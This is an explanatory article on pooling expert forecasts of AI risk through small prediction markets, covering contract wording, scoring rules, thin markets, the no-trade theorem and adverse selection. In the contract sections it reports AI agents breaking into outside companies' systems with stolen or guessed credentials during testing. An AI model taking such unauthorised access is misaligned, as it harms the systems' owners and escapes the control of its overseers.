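# Pooling expert forecasts of AI risk through trading in small markets

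## How a market turns a few opinions into a probability

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payoff depends on a future event. Those who think the event likely buy, those who think it unlikely sell, and the trading price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) reports that such markets have produced forecasts at least as accurate as the alternatives in politics, business, disease surveillance and entertainment. In most of those fields, the answer comes within months and plenty of people are willing to trade. Forecasts of AI risk lack both advantages because many of the events are years away, some of the questions may never be settled, and few people know enough to hold an informed opinion.

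### The event contract

People trade event contracts, each of which pays 1 unit if a stated event happens and 0 if it does not. The unit can be a dollar, a thousand dollars or a token.

Suppose a trader believes that the event has a probability of 20%. If she buys a contract at 0.15, she gains 0.85 with probability 0.2 and loses 0.15 with probability 0.8. Her expected gain is 0.17 − 0.12 = 0.05, which is her probability minus the price, so she expects to gain by buying at any price below 0.20. At 0.30, buying would lose her 0.10 on average, so she sells instead. She can sell without already owning a contract. She adds 0.70 of her own money to the buyer's 0.30, and the market's organiser holds the full unit until the outcome is clear.

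Each trade therefore shows only whether the trader thinks the probability is above or below the price. The arithmetic assumes that she is risk-neutral, caring only about her average gain. Most people want some margin before they commit money, which is one of several reasons the price can differ from the probability. Chen and colleagues say only that the price "is thought to reflect" what the traders collectively believe.

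### Few experts, far apart

Expertise on AI risk is scarce. Organisations devoted to AI safety employed roughly a thousand people in 2025, on a rough count that misses many academics, and only a fraction of them work on any one risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Participants needed two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey. Other channels brought the panel to 272, but its members rated only the risks they knew about, which left between 34 and 163 raters per risk. A market requires more of people than a survey does, because they must stake something and keep paying attention, so a group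 of ten on one set of questions is plausible.

Employers further shrink the pool of traders, often by excluding the people who know most. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) found few explicit policies among the more than 100 companies and firms it contacted. OpenAI was an exception. It had banned staff from betting on confidential information and had fired a worker who did so. In May 2026 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, alleging that he used unpublished search data to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, a large public prediction market. According to WCBI's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million* (2026), Polymarket had by then rewritten its rules to exclude anyone who might hold confidential information about an event or could influence its outcome. Read literally, such a rule would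 exclude both engineers trying to automate AI research and officials drafting AI laws. A private market can set its own admission rules, but employees who join would still be bound by their duty of confidence.

The people who remain disagree a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% likelihood that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave 30%. Estimates of catastrophe vary even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority with high figures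 pulled the mean up to 16.2%. The self-selected audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% to a closely related question before the event began. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

Experts disagree about AI risk, so anyone who needs a single number has to combine their answers, and the choice of method can matter as much as the answers. The same 1,321 replies yield 5% or 16.2%, depending on the method. Discussion does not reliably resolve the disagreement. After three rounds of feedback, Saeri and colleagues' panel still diverged sharply on the probability of catastrophic outcomes. An organiser also cannot give more weight to the people with the best past forecasts, because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, experts have no track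 record on the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence).

A market weights each person's opinion by how much she is willing to stake at the current price, so someone with good evidence can trade heavily and someone with a vague hunch can stay out. But stakes also reflect wealth and overconfidence. Losses correct for this over time when people trade on hundreds of questions that resolve quickly, but hardly at all when they trade on a handful of questions about 2030.

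### Ten experts and three questions

The example that follows here and in later sections is invented, including the people and all their numbers. Ten experts forecast three yes/no questions:

- A: a severe AI-caused incident occurs by the end of 2030.
- B: a law requiring a licence for frontier training, the training of the most capable AI models, takes effect by the end of 2028.
- C: an automated AI researcher exists by the end of 2028.

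Each question has two possible answers, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations, called states. "No incident, a licensing law, an automated researcher" is one state. A list of probabilities for all eight, adding up to 1, is a joint distribution. The probability of A is the sum of the probabilities of the four states in which A occurs, and the same list also gives the probability of A given C. Conditional probabilities matter because an expert may be confident that an automated researcher would make A more likely without having a firm view on A alone.

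Suppose the ten experts privately give A probabilities of 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 12, 20, 25, 40 and 65%. The median is 11% and the mean is 19%.

### Order books and thin markets

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. As soon as a new order arrives, the exchange compares it with the list. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes the usual rule, price-time priority, which fills the offer with the best price first and, among offers at the same price, the earliest. Four of the ten experts have posted offers on A.

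| Offer | Price | Contracts | Poster's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 0.18 | 20 | 10% |
| Sell | 0.15 | 50 | 8% |
| Buy | 0.08 | 30 | 12% |
| Buy | 0.03 | 40 | 5% |

No trade happens yet, because the highest buying price, 0.08, is below the lowest selling price, 0.15. The 0.07 gap between them is the bid-ask spread. Now the expert who believes 20% orders 60 contracts at no more than 0.18 each. She gets 50 at 0.15 and 10 at 0.18, paying 9.30 in all. She expects to receive 0.20 × 60 = 12, for an expected gain of 2.70.

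Her single order has used up the cheaper offer and moved the latest price from 0.15 to 0.18. When the expert who believes 65% arrives, he would buy several hundred contracts, but only ten are for sale. To get more, he can post an offer to buy and wait. An observer who wants a probability also has difficulty, because the latest trade gives 18% while the midpoint between the best remaining offers, 0.08 and 0.18, gives 13%. At that point, five of the ten experts, including the one who believes 65%, have not traded or posted an offer.

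A market of ten experts is thin, meaning it has so few buyers and sellers that a trader often finds no counterparty or moves the price by trading. In *Thin Markets*, Rostek and Weretka (2008) treat the effect of a trader's own orders on the price as the defining sign of thinness, and also list low volume, high volatility and wide spreads. Large investors face this problem even on the New York Stock Exchange, so they split their orders. Only about 20% of the value of institutional trades there is complete within a day, and more than half takes at least four days. Waiting helps on an exchange because new counterparties keep arriving, but a trader who waits in a market of ten experts will mostly find the same nine people.

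A thin market also tends to stay thin. Chen and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which people stay away because there is nobody to trade with, and their absence discourages others from joining. Outsiders may not correct a wrong price either. Rostek and Weretka note that in a thin market a trader's own effect on the price limits the profit from correcting an error, so even a small fixed cost of entry can keep people out. To trade on a question about AI, outsiders must also learn enough to have a view.

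A market can still work with few traders. Aldridge cites experiments by the economist Vernon Smith, published in 1962, in which order-matching markets with few traders reached nearly full efficiency almost at once, even though no trader knew what the goods were worth to the others. Gode and Sunder later came close to the same result with simulated traders that bid at random and were barred only from trading at a loss. But these laboratory markets give participants different private values for the same good, so there are gains from trade by design. A contract on A pays every holder the same amount. The ten experts differ only in their beliefs, which gives them a much weaker reason to trade.

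### Scoring a probability

Whether a probability comes from a price or from one expert, its users need a way to say how good it was. One standard measure is the log score, a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who says 20% scores ln 0.2 = −1.61 if the event happens and ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it does not. The scores are never positive, but an organiser can add a fixed sum to make the payments so without changing the incentives. (Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, use the opposite sign and treat the score as a penalty, which comes to the same thing.)

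The attraction of this formula is that it makes honesty the best policy for a risk-neutral forecaster. Suppose that she believes 20%. If she reports 20%, her expected score is

0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.8 × ln 0.8 = −0.5004.

If she shades her report down to 10%, perhaps to avoid looking alarmist, she expects

0.2 × ln 0.1 + 0.8 × ln 0.9 = −0.5448.

Every other report also has a worse expected score than 20%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule with this property strictly proper. Several rules qualify, including the Brier score, which penalises the squared error. These rules differ most near zero, where many forecasts of catastrophe lie. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another 0.1%, their Brier penalties are almost equal, at 0.98 and 0.998. Their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecaster who said 0% would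 get a log score of minus infinity. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so choosing a rule partly means judging which mistakes matter.

Relative entropy measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and equals zero when the two are the same. Many texts call it the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a distribution *q* and another *p*, it is the sum over all outcomes of *q* × ln(*q*/*p*). With 20% as *q* and 10% as *p*, the calculation is

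0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.0444.

That equals the difference between the two expected scores above. Gneiting and Raftery define this divergence for any proper score as the expected reward a forecaster loses by reporting *p* when she believes *q*. For the log score, it is relative entropy. The divergence is not symmetric. It is 0.0367 when *q* is 10% and *p* is 20%. It works for eight states as well as for two outcomes, so a single number can measure the distance between two experts' entire views of A, B and C.

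### From contract to payment

To run a market on event A, the organiser first writes a contract that defines a severe incident, sets the deadline, and names the rule or person that will resolve the contract, meaning decide whether the event happened and what the contract pays. The experts then submit orders, and the organiser clears them, working out who trades with whom and at what price. An order book clears orders as they arrive, whereas a batch auction gathers them for a fixed period and clears them all at once. Whoever commissioned the forecast then reads a probability from the resulting price.

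The last step is payment. If a severe incident has occurred by the end of 2030, the expert who paid 9.30 for 60 contracts receives 60. If none has, she receives nothing. Either way, the expert who sold her the first 50 has had 42.50 of his own money tied up since the day of the trade.

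## Writing a contract on an AI risk

In the experts' shorthand, question A is whether a severe AI-caused incident occurs by the end of 2030. Nobody could pay out on that wording, because it leaves open what counts as an incident, how bad "severe" is, and what links the harm to an AI system. The organiser has to settle these points before trading starts, because every later clarification moves money from one side to the other. The law firm Steptoe warns that when heavy trading depends on an undefined term, the losers have both a motive and an opportunity to complain.

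### Event and threshold

The site Metaculus pools forecasts without trading. In one vague question, Metaculus (2023) asked forecasters when an AI agent would first do significant real-world harm. The question closed to new forecasts in June 2023, and two years later nobody had resolved it.

A can start by defining a single incident, though this is hard to do precisely. On Manifold, users write questions and trade on them, mostly with play money. One question, *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?*, requires the deaths to come from one incident or a clearly linked chain. A trader asked whether a large fleet of self-driving cars would count if it caused 1,000 deaths over time but was safer than human drivers. The question's creator said yes, and the rules have included a summary of that answer since December 2025. The question could therefore resolve yes because of a technology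 that saves lives overall. For A, one incident will mean a single event, or several events within 30 days that share a cause.

A contract on a "severe" incident needs a numerical threshold. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million, so 100 deaths alone reach the threshold. Adding deaths and damage together includes disasters that would fall short on each measure separately. If a contract required either 1,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, a disaster with 600 deaths and $5 billion of damage would not qualify, even though its total loss at $10 million a death is $11 billion.

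A contract's threshold can greatly change the forecast. The Metaculus page for dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, also lists two questions about AI malfunctions before 2032. Forecasters gave an 80% chance to a malfunction causing at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but only 40% to one causing at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage.

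The contract must also specify which kinds of damage count. The background notes to Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* mention a wrong chatbot answer that erased $100 billion of shareholder value within hours. If A required only $10 billion in damage, it would pay out on that answer. The billion-dollar question on Manifold excludes most stock market losses, and A needs the same exclusion.

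### Deadline

In a contract, "by the end of 2030" could refer to when an incident happens or when it is reported. The AI company Anthropic found three cases of its Claude models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems only after it reviewed 141,006 past test runs, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May 2026, and Google confirmed it months later, according to a report that Willison (2026) links to.

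Manifold's loss-of-control question covers incidents in 2026 that are publicly documented by 31 December 2026. A disaster that December would therefore not count if investigators explained it only in January. Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027* concerns the theft of OpenAI's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Its 7% forecast is for a confirmed theft, so the probability of any theft could be higher.

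Under contract A, the incident must begin by 31 December 2030, but evidence of it may arrive until 31 December 2031. The extra year ties up traders' money for longer, which can itself affect the price.

### Attribution to AI

As drafted so far, "AI-caused" might cover an explosion at a chemical plant that used a chatbot to write its safety manual. A but-for test, which requires that the harm would not have happened without the AI, is stricter but still too broad. It would count an attack by a terrorist who needed a chatbot's explanations to build the weapon, and harm from a faulty bridge that an AI designed and an engineer approved.

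Existing contracts differ on which damage counts when a person is involved. If someone orders an AI agent to shut down a power grid and leaves the planning to it, the resulting damage counts under a February 2025 update to the billion-dollar question on Manifold. It does not count under the loss-of-control question, which excludes misuse by humans. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* also excludes agents that people deploy to do harm. After a trader asked about a billion-dollar bug in AI-written code, the question's creator excluded damage from such code if a person approves and deploys it.

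The word "rogue" can make a contract too narrow. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* excludes incidents in which the operators knew about the risks and ignored them. The contract would not cover a company that dismissed warnings and then lost control of its system, though many buyers would have had that case in mind.

A instead requires the harm to follow from actions that an AI system chose and carried out without a person approving each one, regardless of who set its goal. The but-for test also applies.

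### Evidence, judges and secrets

The organiser might let A pay on entries in a public incident database. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs one with AI-generated summaries. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The OECD's database has two entries on the break-in, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) and *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), so a contract that counted entries would count it twice. The second entry dates the break-in to 22 July, but METR (2026), an evaluation group that investigated without payment from OpenAI, focused mostly on 7 to 13 July.

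A contract that relies on a single source can settle on unreliable information. Kalshi, a US exchange, settled a market on the Oscars' television audience using the first figures in the New York Times, although the paper printed higher ones the next day. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* also describes a Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture a Ukrainian town, which relied on one institute's map. Hours before resolution, the map was changed without the institute's approval to show the town as captured, and the contract paid Yes. Contract A therefore allows any credible evidence and a year for corrections, but people must then weigh the evidence.

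At Kalshi, a staff member decides how a contract resolves. Polymarket sends disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, and voters on the losing side forfeit coins to the winners. A Wall Street Journal investigation, as reported by The Defiant, found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed markets. It also found that in about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result.

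Even an honest judge can struggle to apply a rule about motives. In January 2026, US forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president. Polymarket had defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control" over territory, and it resolved the contract No, which angered traders who had bet on Yes. A clause about what an AI system intended would be even harder to apply. Different judges can also rule differently on the same facts. According to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026), Polymarket ruled that Cardi B's dancing at the Super Bowl was a performance, while Kalshi essentially gave refunds.

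In a market of ten experts, a judge drawn from the group would decide whether colleagues win or lose money, and would perhaps rule on an employer's conduct. A market this small needs outside judges who hold no contracts and earn a fixed fee. They could rule on a dozen invented cases before trading opens, so that everyone sees how they read the terms.

Some evidence of AI incidents may never become public. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, points out that companies have reasons to hide such incidents, and that OpenAI had more reason to come forward because Hugging Face had already reported a break-in. If an AI-run attack did $20 billion of damage and a government classified the cause, a contract that requires public proof would pay nothing.

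Cancelling the contract and returning everyone's money changes what the price means, although it seems fairer. If A has a probability of 10% and three in ten true cases would end in a refund, then of 100 possible futures, 7 pay Yes, 90 pay No and 3 are refunded. The break-even price is 7/97, or about 0.072. A partial payment avoids this problem. Manifold's *Did DOGE cause a data breach during 2025?*, on a US government office, allows a percentage payout if a breach occurs but its cause is unclear. If A's judges thought the classified attack 60% likely to qualify, each contract would pay 0.60.

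### The finished contract and the break-ins of 2026

With these repairs, A reads:

> This contract pays 1 unit if an incident causes at least $10 billion of harm in 2026 prices, counting each death as $10 million. The incident must begin after trading opens and no later than 31 December 2030. An incident is a single event, or several events within 30 days that share a cause. Harm includes deaths, physical damage, and the costs of repair and interruption, but not falls in share prices or lost reputation. The harm must follow from actions that an AI system selected and carried out without a person approving each one, and must be harm that would not otherwise have occurred. Three named people with no stake in the market decide by majority whether the incident qualifies, by 31 December 2031, using any evidence they find credible. If secret or conflicting evidence prevents a decision, the contract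 pays the median of the probabilities they give to a qualifying incident.

The Hugging Face break-in meets the attribution test. Hugging Face found that an autonomous agent system drove the intrusion "end to end" (The Debrief, 2026), and OpenAI staff said repeatedly that the AI had acted in a way their company "did not intend" (Fortune, 2026). Mugglehead cites Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor who wanted the focus on OpenAI's testing methods instead of on an AI going rogue. A judge could agree with him and still find the test met, because A depends on who selected the actions, not on who is to blame.

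Other wordings would be harder to apply. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* requires a deployed system that is "not just a lab demo". According to another article in Fortune (2026), the Hugging Face attackers included an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing. A strict judge could therefore exclude them.

A does not use the word "unauthorised", but a contract on break-ins would need it. The agents at Hugging Face used stolen credentials, so few would dispute that their access was unauthorised. Gemini guessed passwords in one of its three cases. In the other two it used credentials from a public repository, and someone could argue that the owners had failed to restrict access. Such a contract should depend on whether the owner gave permission, however weak the security was.

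The break-in does not meet A's severity requirement. The agents reached internal datasets and several credentials, but the reported harm is far below $10 billion, and A excludes the damage to OpenAI's reputation. A contract that left "severe" to common sense might have paid out, because OpenAI said it had found nothing else at that "level of severity or scale", according to Fortune (2026).

### A question that matters or one that can be settled

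*Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) describes a trade-off between interest and contractability, meaning how well people can write an outcome into a contract. The outcomes people care about most are often impossible to specify fully. Markets have attracted traders with or without detailed rules. Traders used both the Iowa Electronic Markets, which issued prospectuses of several pages, and the rival exchange Tradesports, which often gave one sentence. Tradesports had to interpret its wording as events unfolded. When Yasser Arafat fell ill in 2004, it ruled that his death would count as departing the Palestinian state but that leaving for medical treatment in Paris would not.

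Some contracts on AI are easy to settle but provide little information about risk. Polymarket's *Will AI be charged with a crime before 2027?* pays if a US jurisdiction indicts an AI system itself, rather than just its maker. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026* is settled using a public leaderboard, with alphabetical order as the last tie-break. A forecaster could answer both questions correctly and learn almost nothing about A.

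Organisers can look for a proxy, a nearer-term event that is correlated with the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute studied which questions AI experts considered the best indicators of catastrophic risk. One of them became Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, which covers shutdowns due to power-seeking behaviour. Such shutdowns are closely related to the risk, but the correlation could weaken or reverse. More shutdowns might mean AI systems had become more dangerous, or that companies had become quicker to stop them.

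Wolfers and Zitzewitz illustrate this drift with crime in Baghdad. A contract would probably have to use reported crime, but reports may fall once true crime gets bad enough, and people who can influence the figures may have reasons to do so. The same could happen with break-ins by AI agents. Suppose there are 10 break-ins one year and companies disclose 80% of them, then 20 the next year and companies disclose 30%. Reported break-ins fall from 8 to 6 while the true number doubles. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights* has this weakness because it pays only if a company discloses the theft.

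A proxy can also stop being useful once the event it tracks has happened. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) had a median date of November 2028, and forecasters gave only a 25% chance to a date before April 2027. On a natural reading, the 2026 break-ins already met the question's terms, so it can no longer indicate whether a $10 billion disaster is becoming more likely.

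### Yes/no, numerical and date contracts

A yes/no contract pays the same for a $10 billion disaster as for the end of civilisation, while a numerical contract can pay more for greater harm. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) explains that the form of the payoff determines which feature of traders' expectations the price reveals. If the payoff is proportional to the harm, the price reveals the average harm traders expect, which a small chance of an enormous loss can dominate.

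In Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, nearly all of the expected harm came from a range that traders thought unlikely. The market had very few traders. They put 64% on the lowest range, below 100 deaths or $100 million, and 5% on the open-ended top range, above 100,000 deaths or $100 billion. Manifold nonetheless showed an expected outcome of 142,000 deaths or $142 billion. If the other ranges are valued at their midpoints, they contribute only about 3,000 deaths or $3 billion of that. The rest depends on the 5% and the value Manifold assigned to the top range. Capping the payment limits the problem, but the price then doesn't measure harm above the cap.

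Date contracts suit people who think an event is coming but disagree about when. An organiser can build one from a series of yes/no contracts with successive deadlines. The billion-dollar question on Manifold gave 53% for 2028 or earlier, 55% for 2029 or earlier and 71% for 2030 or earlier, which implies a 2% chance for 2029 and a 16% chance for 2030. There is no obvious reason for 2030 to be eight times as dangerous as 2029, so thin trading is a likelier explanation. The series also needs an outcome for "later or never", so that traders who expect no disaster have something to buy.

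### How doubt about the resolver enters the price

Traders buy a claim on the judges' decision, which can differ from what happened. Suppose A has a probability of 10%. The judges miss 20% of true cases, perhaps because the evidence stays secret, and wrongly declare 2% of false ones. For a risk-neutral trader, the contract is worth

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.098.

The two errors nearly cancel here only because the event's probability is close to 9%, the point at which they balance exactly. At a probability of 40%, the contract would be worth 0.332, well below the true probability. False alarms matter most for the rarest catastrophes. At a probability of 1%, the contract would be worth 0.0278, nearly three times too much, and only 29% of Yes decisions would be correct. Even if the event were impossible, the contract would be worth 0.02.

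Someone who knew both error rates could correct the distortion by subtracting 0.02 from the price and dividing by 0.78. A price of 0.05 would then mean a probability of about 3.8%. But nobody knows the rates in advance for a new kind of incident, and traders will guess differently. For example, two experts might both give A a probability of 10%. If one accepts the figures above, she values the contract at about 0.10. If the other expects the judges to declare that A happened in 10% of the cases where it didn't, he values it at 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17. They would trade at 0.13, and in a market of ten people that trade could move the price by several points even though nobody had learned anything about AI.

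## Why a few well-informed people may not trade with each other

Even after the terms of contract A are settled, the ten experts may not trade it. Someone who offers a bet usually thinks she knows something the others don't, and anyone considering the other side has to wonder what it is.

### The no-trade theorem

Suppose an expert gives C, the arrival of an automated AI researcher by the end of 2028, a probability of 40%. A colleague at an AI company offers to buy contracts on C from him at 0.50. At his current estimate, he would expect to gain 0.10 on each. But she has seen unpublished results, and she would be unlikely to offer 0.50 if they were poor. If her offer alone raises his estimate to 60%, he would expect to lose 0.10 per contract by selling at 0.50, so he declines.

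Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that this kind of reasoning rules out every such trade under four conditions:

- Nobody has another reason to trade, such as insuring against a loss. Before the new information arrives, no trade could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.
- Nobody enjoys risk for its own sake.
- The traders agree on how to read evidence. They may start with different probabilities for C, but they agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be if C were coming and if it were not.
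- It is common knowledge that every trader finds the deal acceptable. Everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Traders can reason this way only if their rationality is common knowledge too.

Many versions of the theorem assume a common prior, meaning that the traders would give every event the same probability if they had the same information. This is a stronger assumption than agreement on evidence. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* presents the common-prior version as the simplest.

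The proof is by contradiction. If some circumstances led to a trade that all the traders would accept, they could have agreed beforehand to make it whenever those circumstances arose. That agreement would have made someone better off and nobody worse off, but by assumption no such agreement was available at the start. The argument doesn't depend on how a market matches orders, so the theorem covers order books, auctions and private bets.

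Milgrom and Stokey's example can be written as a bet on C. An unpublished test of AI systems has five possible results, and two of the experts, Ruth and Daniel, each get only partial information about the result. Out of 100 equally likely cases, the results and outcomes are distributed as follows.

| Test result | C happens | C does not happen | Ruth learns | Daniel learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
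| 1 | 20 | 5 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

The true result is 3, and Ruth is considering buying a contract from Daniel at 0.50. She knows the result is 3 or 4, and C happens in 20 of those 30 cases, so the contract seems worth 0.67 to her. Daniel knows the result is 2 or 3, and C happens in 10 of those 30 cases, so the contract seems worth 0.33 to him. Each expects to gain 0.17, and if they reason no further, they trade.

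They also trade if each thinks one step further. Ruth can work out that Daniel, going by his own evidence, would sell at both result 3 and result 4, so she seems to learn nothing from his willingness to sell.

Ruth and Daniel reach a different conclusion if each considers what the other's willingness to trade reveals. Daniel would refuse to sell at result 1, where C happens in 20 of 25 cases. So if Ruth had learned "1 or 2" and Daniel was willing to sell, she would infer result 2, where C happens in only 5 of 20 cases, and refuse to buy. She would also refuse at result 5. She would therefore buy only if she had learned "3 or 4", and by the same reasoning Daniel would sell only if he had learned "2 or 3". If both are willing, the result must be 3, where C has a 50% chance of happening and a contract at 0.50 offers neither of them an expected gain. A small fee or a slight dislike of risk is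 then enough to stop the trade.

Real people often stop reasoning earlier. In a laboratory bargaining experiment by Carrillo and Palfrey, participants traded between 16% and 32% of the time, although theory predicts no trade. In most cases the buyers gained at the sellers' expense. An organiser could get ten experts to trade a little in the same way, but only if some of them made mistakes.

### Disagreement that survives argument

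The theorem applies poorly to AI risk because experts still disagree after hearing each other's arguments, as Saeri and colleagues' panel did. If the expert who gives A a 65% probability has already heard and rejected the argument for 2%, he learns little from an offer to sell at 0.11. At that price, five of the ten experts would want to buy and five would want to sell.

Theorists disagree about how much of the trade between people different priors can explain. Morris (2024) shows that a common prior is both necessary and sufficient to rule out trade between risk-neutral people. Gizatulina and Hellman (2019), in *No trade and yes trade theorems for heterogeneous priors*, argue that speculative trade is impossible even without a common prior, as long as rationality is common knowledge. They say trade becomes possible once one party thinks there is even a slight chance that the other is irrational.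 The dispute hardly matters for ten experts on AI risk, since at least one of them very likely doubts another's reasoning.

Different starting probabilities may support only one round of trade. Once the experts have traded on them, nobody wants to trade further, and Milgrom and Stokey's result applies again. If Ruth later hears privately of a near miss at an AI company, and everyone agrees on what near misses mean, the others can infer the news from her wish to buy more contracts on A.

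Trade can resume when experts disagree about what the evidence means. Suppose two experts each give A a 10% chance, and then AI agents break into another company. One thinks such a break-in is twice as likely if A is going to happen, so her odds go from 1:9 to 2:9 and her probability rises to 18%. The other thinks a break-in is equally likely either way and stays at 10%. They can now trade at 0.14, even though neither has private information.

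*Disagreement, Information, and Trade* finds that when people have different priors, they trade on their disagreements and not on their private information, which often impedes trade just as it does under a common prior. Someone who commissions a forecast might prefer the opposite, because a survey could already have shown where the experts disagree. Evidence that only one expert holds would be more useful, but it is much less likely to produce a trade.

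A price can still move without a trade. When Ruth tries to buy, the others may withdraw their offers and post higher ones, and Milgrom and Stokey show that in principle the change in prices can convey everything the traders know. But Ruth then earns nothing for learning about the near miss. Milgrom and Stokey ask why traders would gather information they cannot profit from. *More on Arrow’s Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021), a post on the economics blog Uneasy Money, quotes this question as a troubling implication of their argument.

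### Adverse selection

An expert who posts an offer to sell A at 0.15 cannot choose who accepts it. Anyone who has just learned of a serious incident will accept at once, while someone with reassuring news will not. This is adverse selection, in which the people most eager to accept an offer are those who know it is bad for the person who made it.

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) models how the presence of insiders affects prices. A market maker, who always quotes one price to buy and another to sell, has no costs and breaks even on average. Some customers are insiders who know the outcome. The others trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, and the market maker cannot tell them apart from the insiders.

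Suppose the market maker thinks A has a 10% chance of happening, half of the customers are insiders, and the rest are equally likely to buy or sell at any price. On average, 5 of every 100 customers are insiders who know that A will happen, and they buy. Another 25 buy for unrelated reasons. The insiders' 5 contracts will pay 5 units, and the other 25 will pay 2.5 on average. The market maker therefore expects to pay 7.5 units on 30 contracts, so it must charge 0.25 per contract to break even, although it values each at 0.10. The same calculation for other shares of insiders gives these prices.

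| Insiders | Market maker buys at | Market maker sells at | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.036 |
| 30% | 0.056 | 0.171 | 0.115 |
| 50% | 0.036 | 0.250 | 0.214 |
| 80% | 0.012 | 0.500 | 0.488 |

The table's results are optimistic because they assume that ordinary customers will pay any price. In another version of the model, they drop out as the price gets worse. Suppose that 130 of 1,000 customers are insiders, and that the most the others will pay for a contract worth 0.10 is spread evenly between 0 and 0.20. If the market maker sells at 0.15, the 13 insiders who know that A will happen cost it 0.85 each, or 11.05 in all. A quarter of the other 870 customers buy, and each overpays by 0.05, which brings in only 10.88. No other selling price breaks even, so the market maker stops selling. Two insiders in a group of ten would be 20% of the customers, more than the 13%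 in this example.

Recruiting only experts makes this worse. In *Comparing Prediction Market Structures, With an Application to Market Making*, Brahma, Das and Magdon-Ismail (2010) note that informed traders will not trade without uninformed ones to profit from. A panel chosen for its knowledge has few uninformed traders, and its members protect themselves with wide margins, like the expert in the earlier order book who gave A a 10% chance but would not sell below 0.18.

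Trading can narrow the spread, because each purchase or sale reveals some of what the insiders know, but it takes many trades. If the market maker starts at even odds and 10% of customers are insiders, Glosten and Milgrom's formula gives an average of about 147 trades before the market maker is 95% sure of the answer. With 20% insiders it takes about 36, which may be more than ten experts will ever make on a question about 2030.

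Large orders also make other traders suspicious. In models such as the one in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985), they take heavy selling as a sign that someone has bad news, and the price falls. An insider's own trades therefore move the price against her.

### Price impact

A trader in a small group can move the price even when nobody has private information. Suppose only three of the ten experts are active, and their probabilities for A are 8%, 12% and 40%. Because they dislike risk, each wants to trade only 10 contracts for every percentage point between the price and their own probability. At a fixed price of 0.20, the expert at 40% would buy 200 contracts, and the experts at 8% and 12% would sell 120 and 80.

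But the price depends on how much each expert trades, and all three know this. *Dynamic Thin Markets* (Rostek and Weretka, 2015) shows that in a market of *n* similar traders, each trades only a fraction 1 − 1/(*n* − 1) of what he would at a fixed price. With three traders, that fraction is half, so the expert at 40% buys 100 contracts instead of 200, and the others sell 60 and 40. The other two are also holding back, and would sell her 200 contracts only at 0.30 each. Given the risk, buying that many at that price would leave her no better off than not trading.

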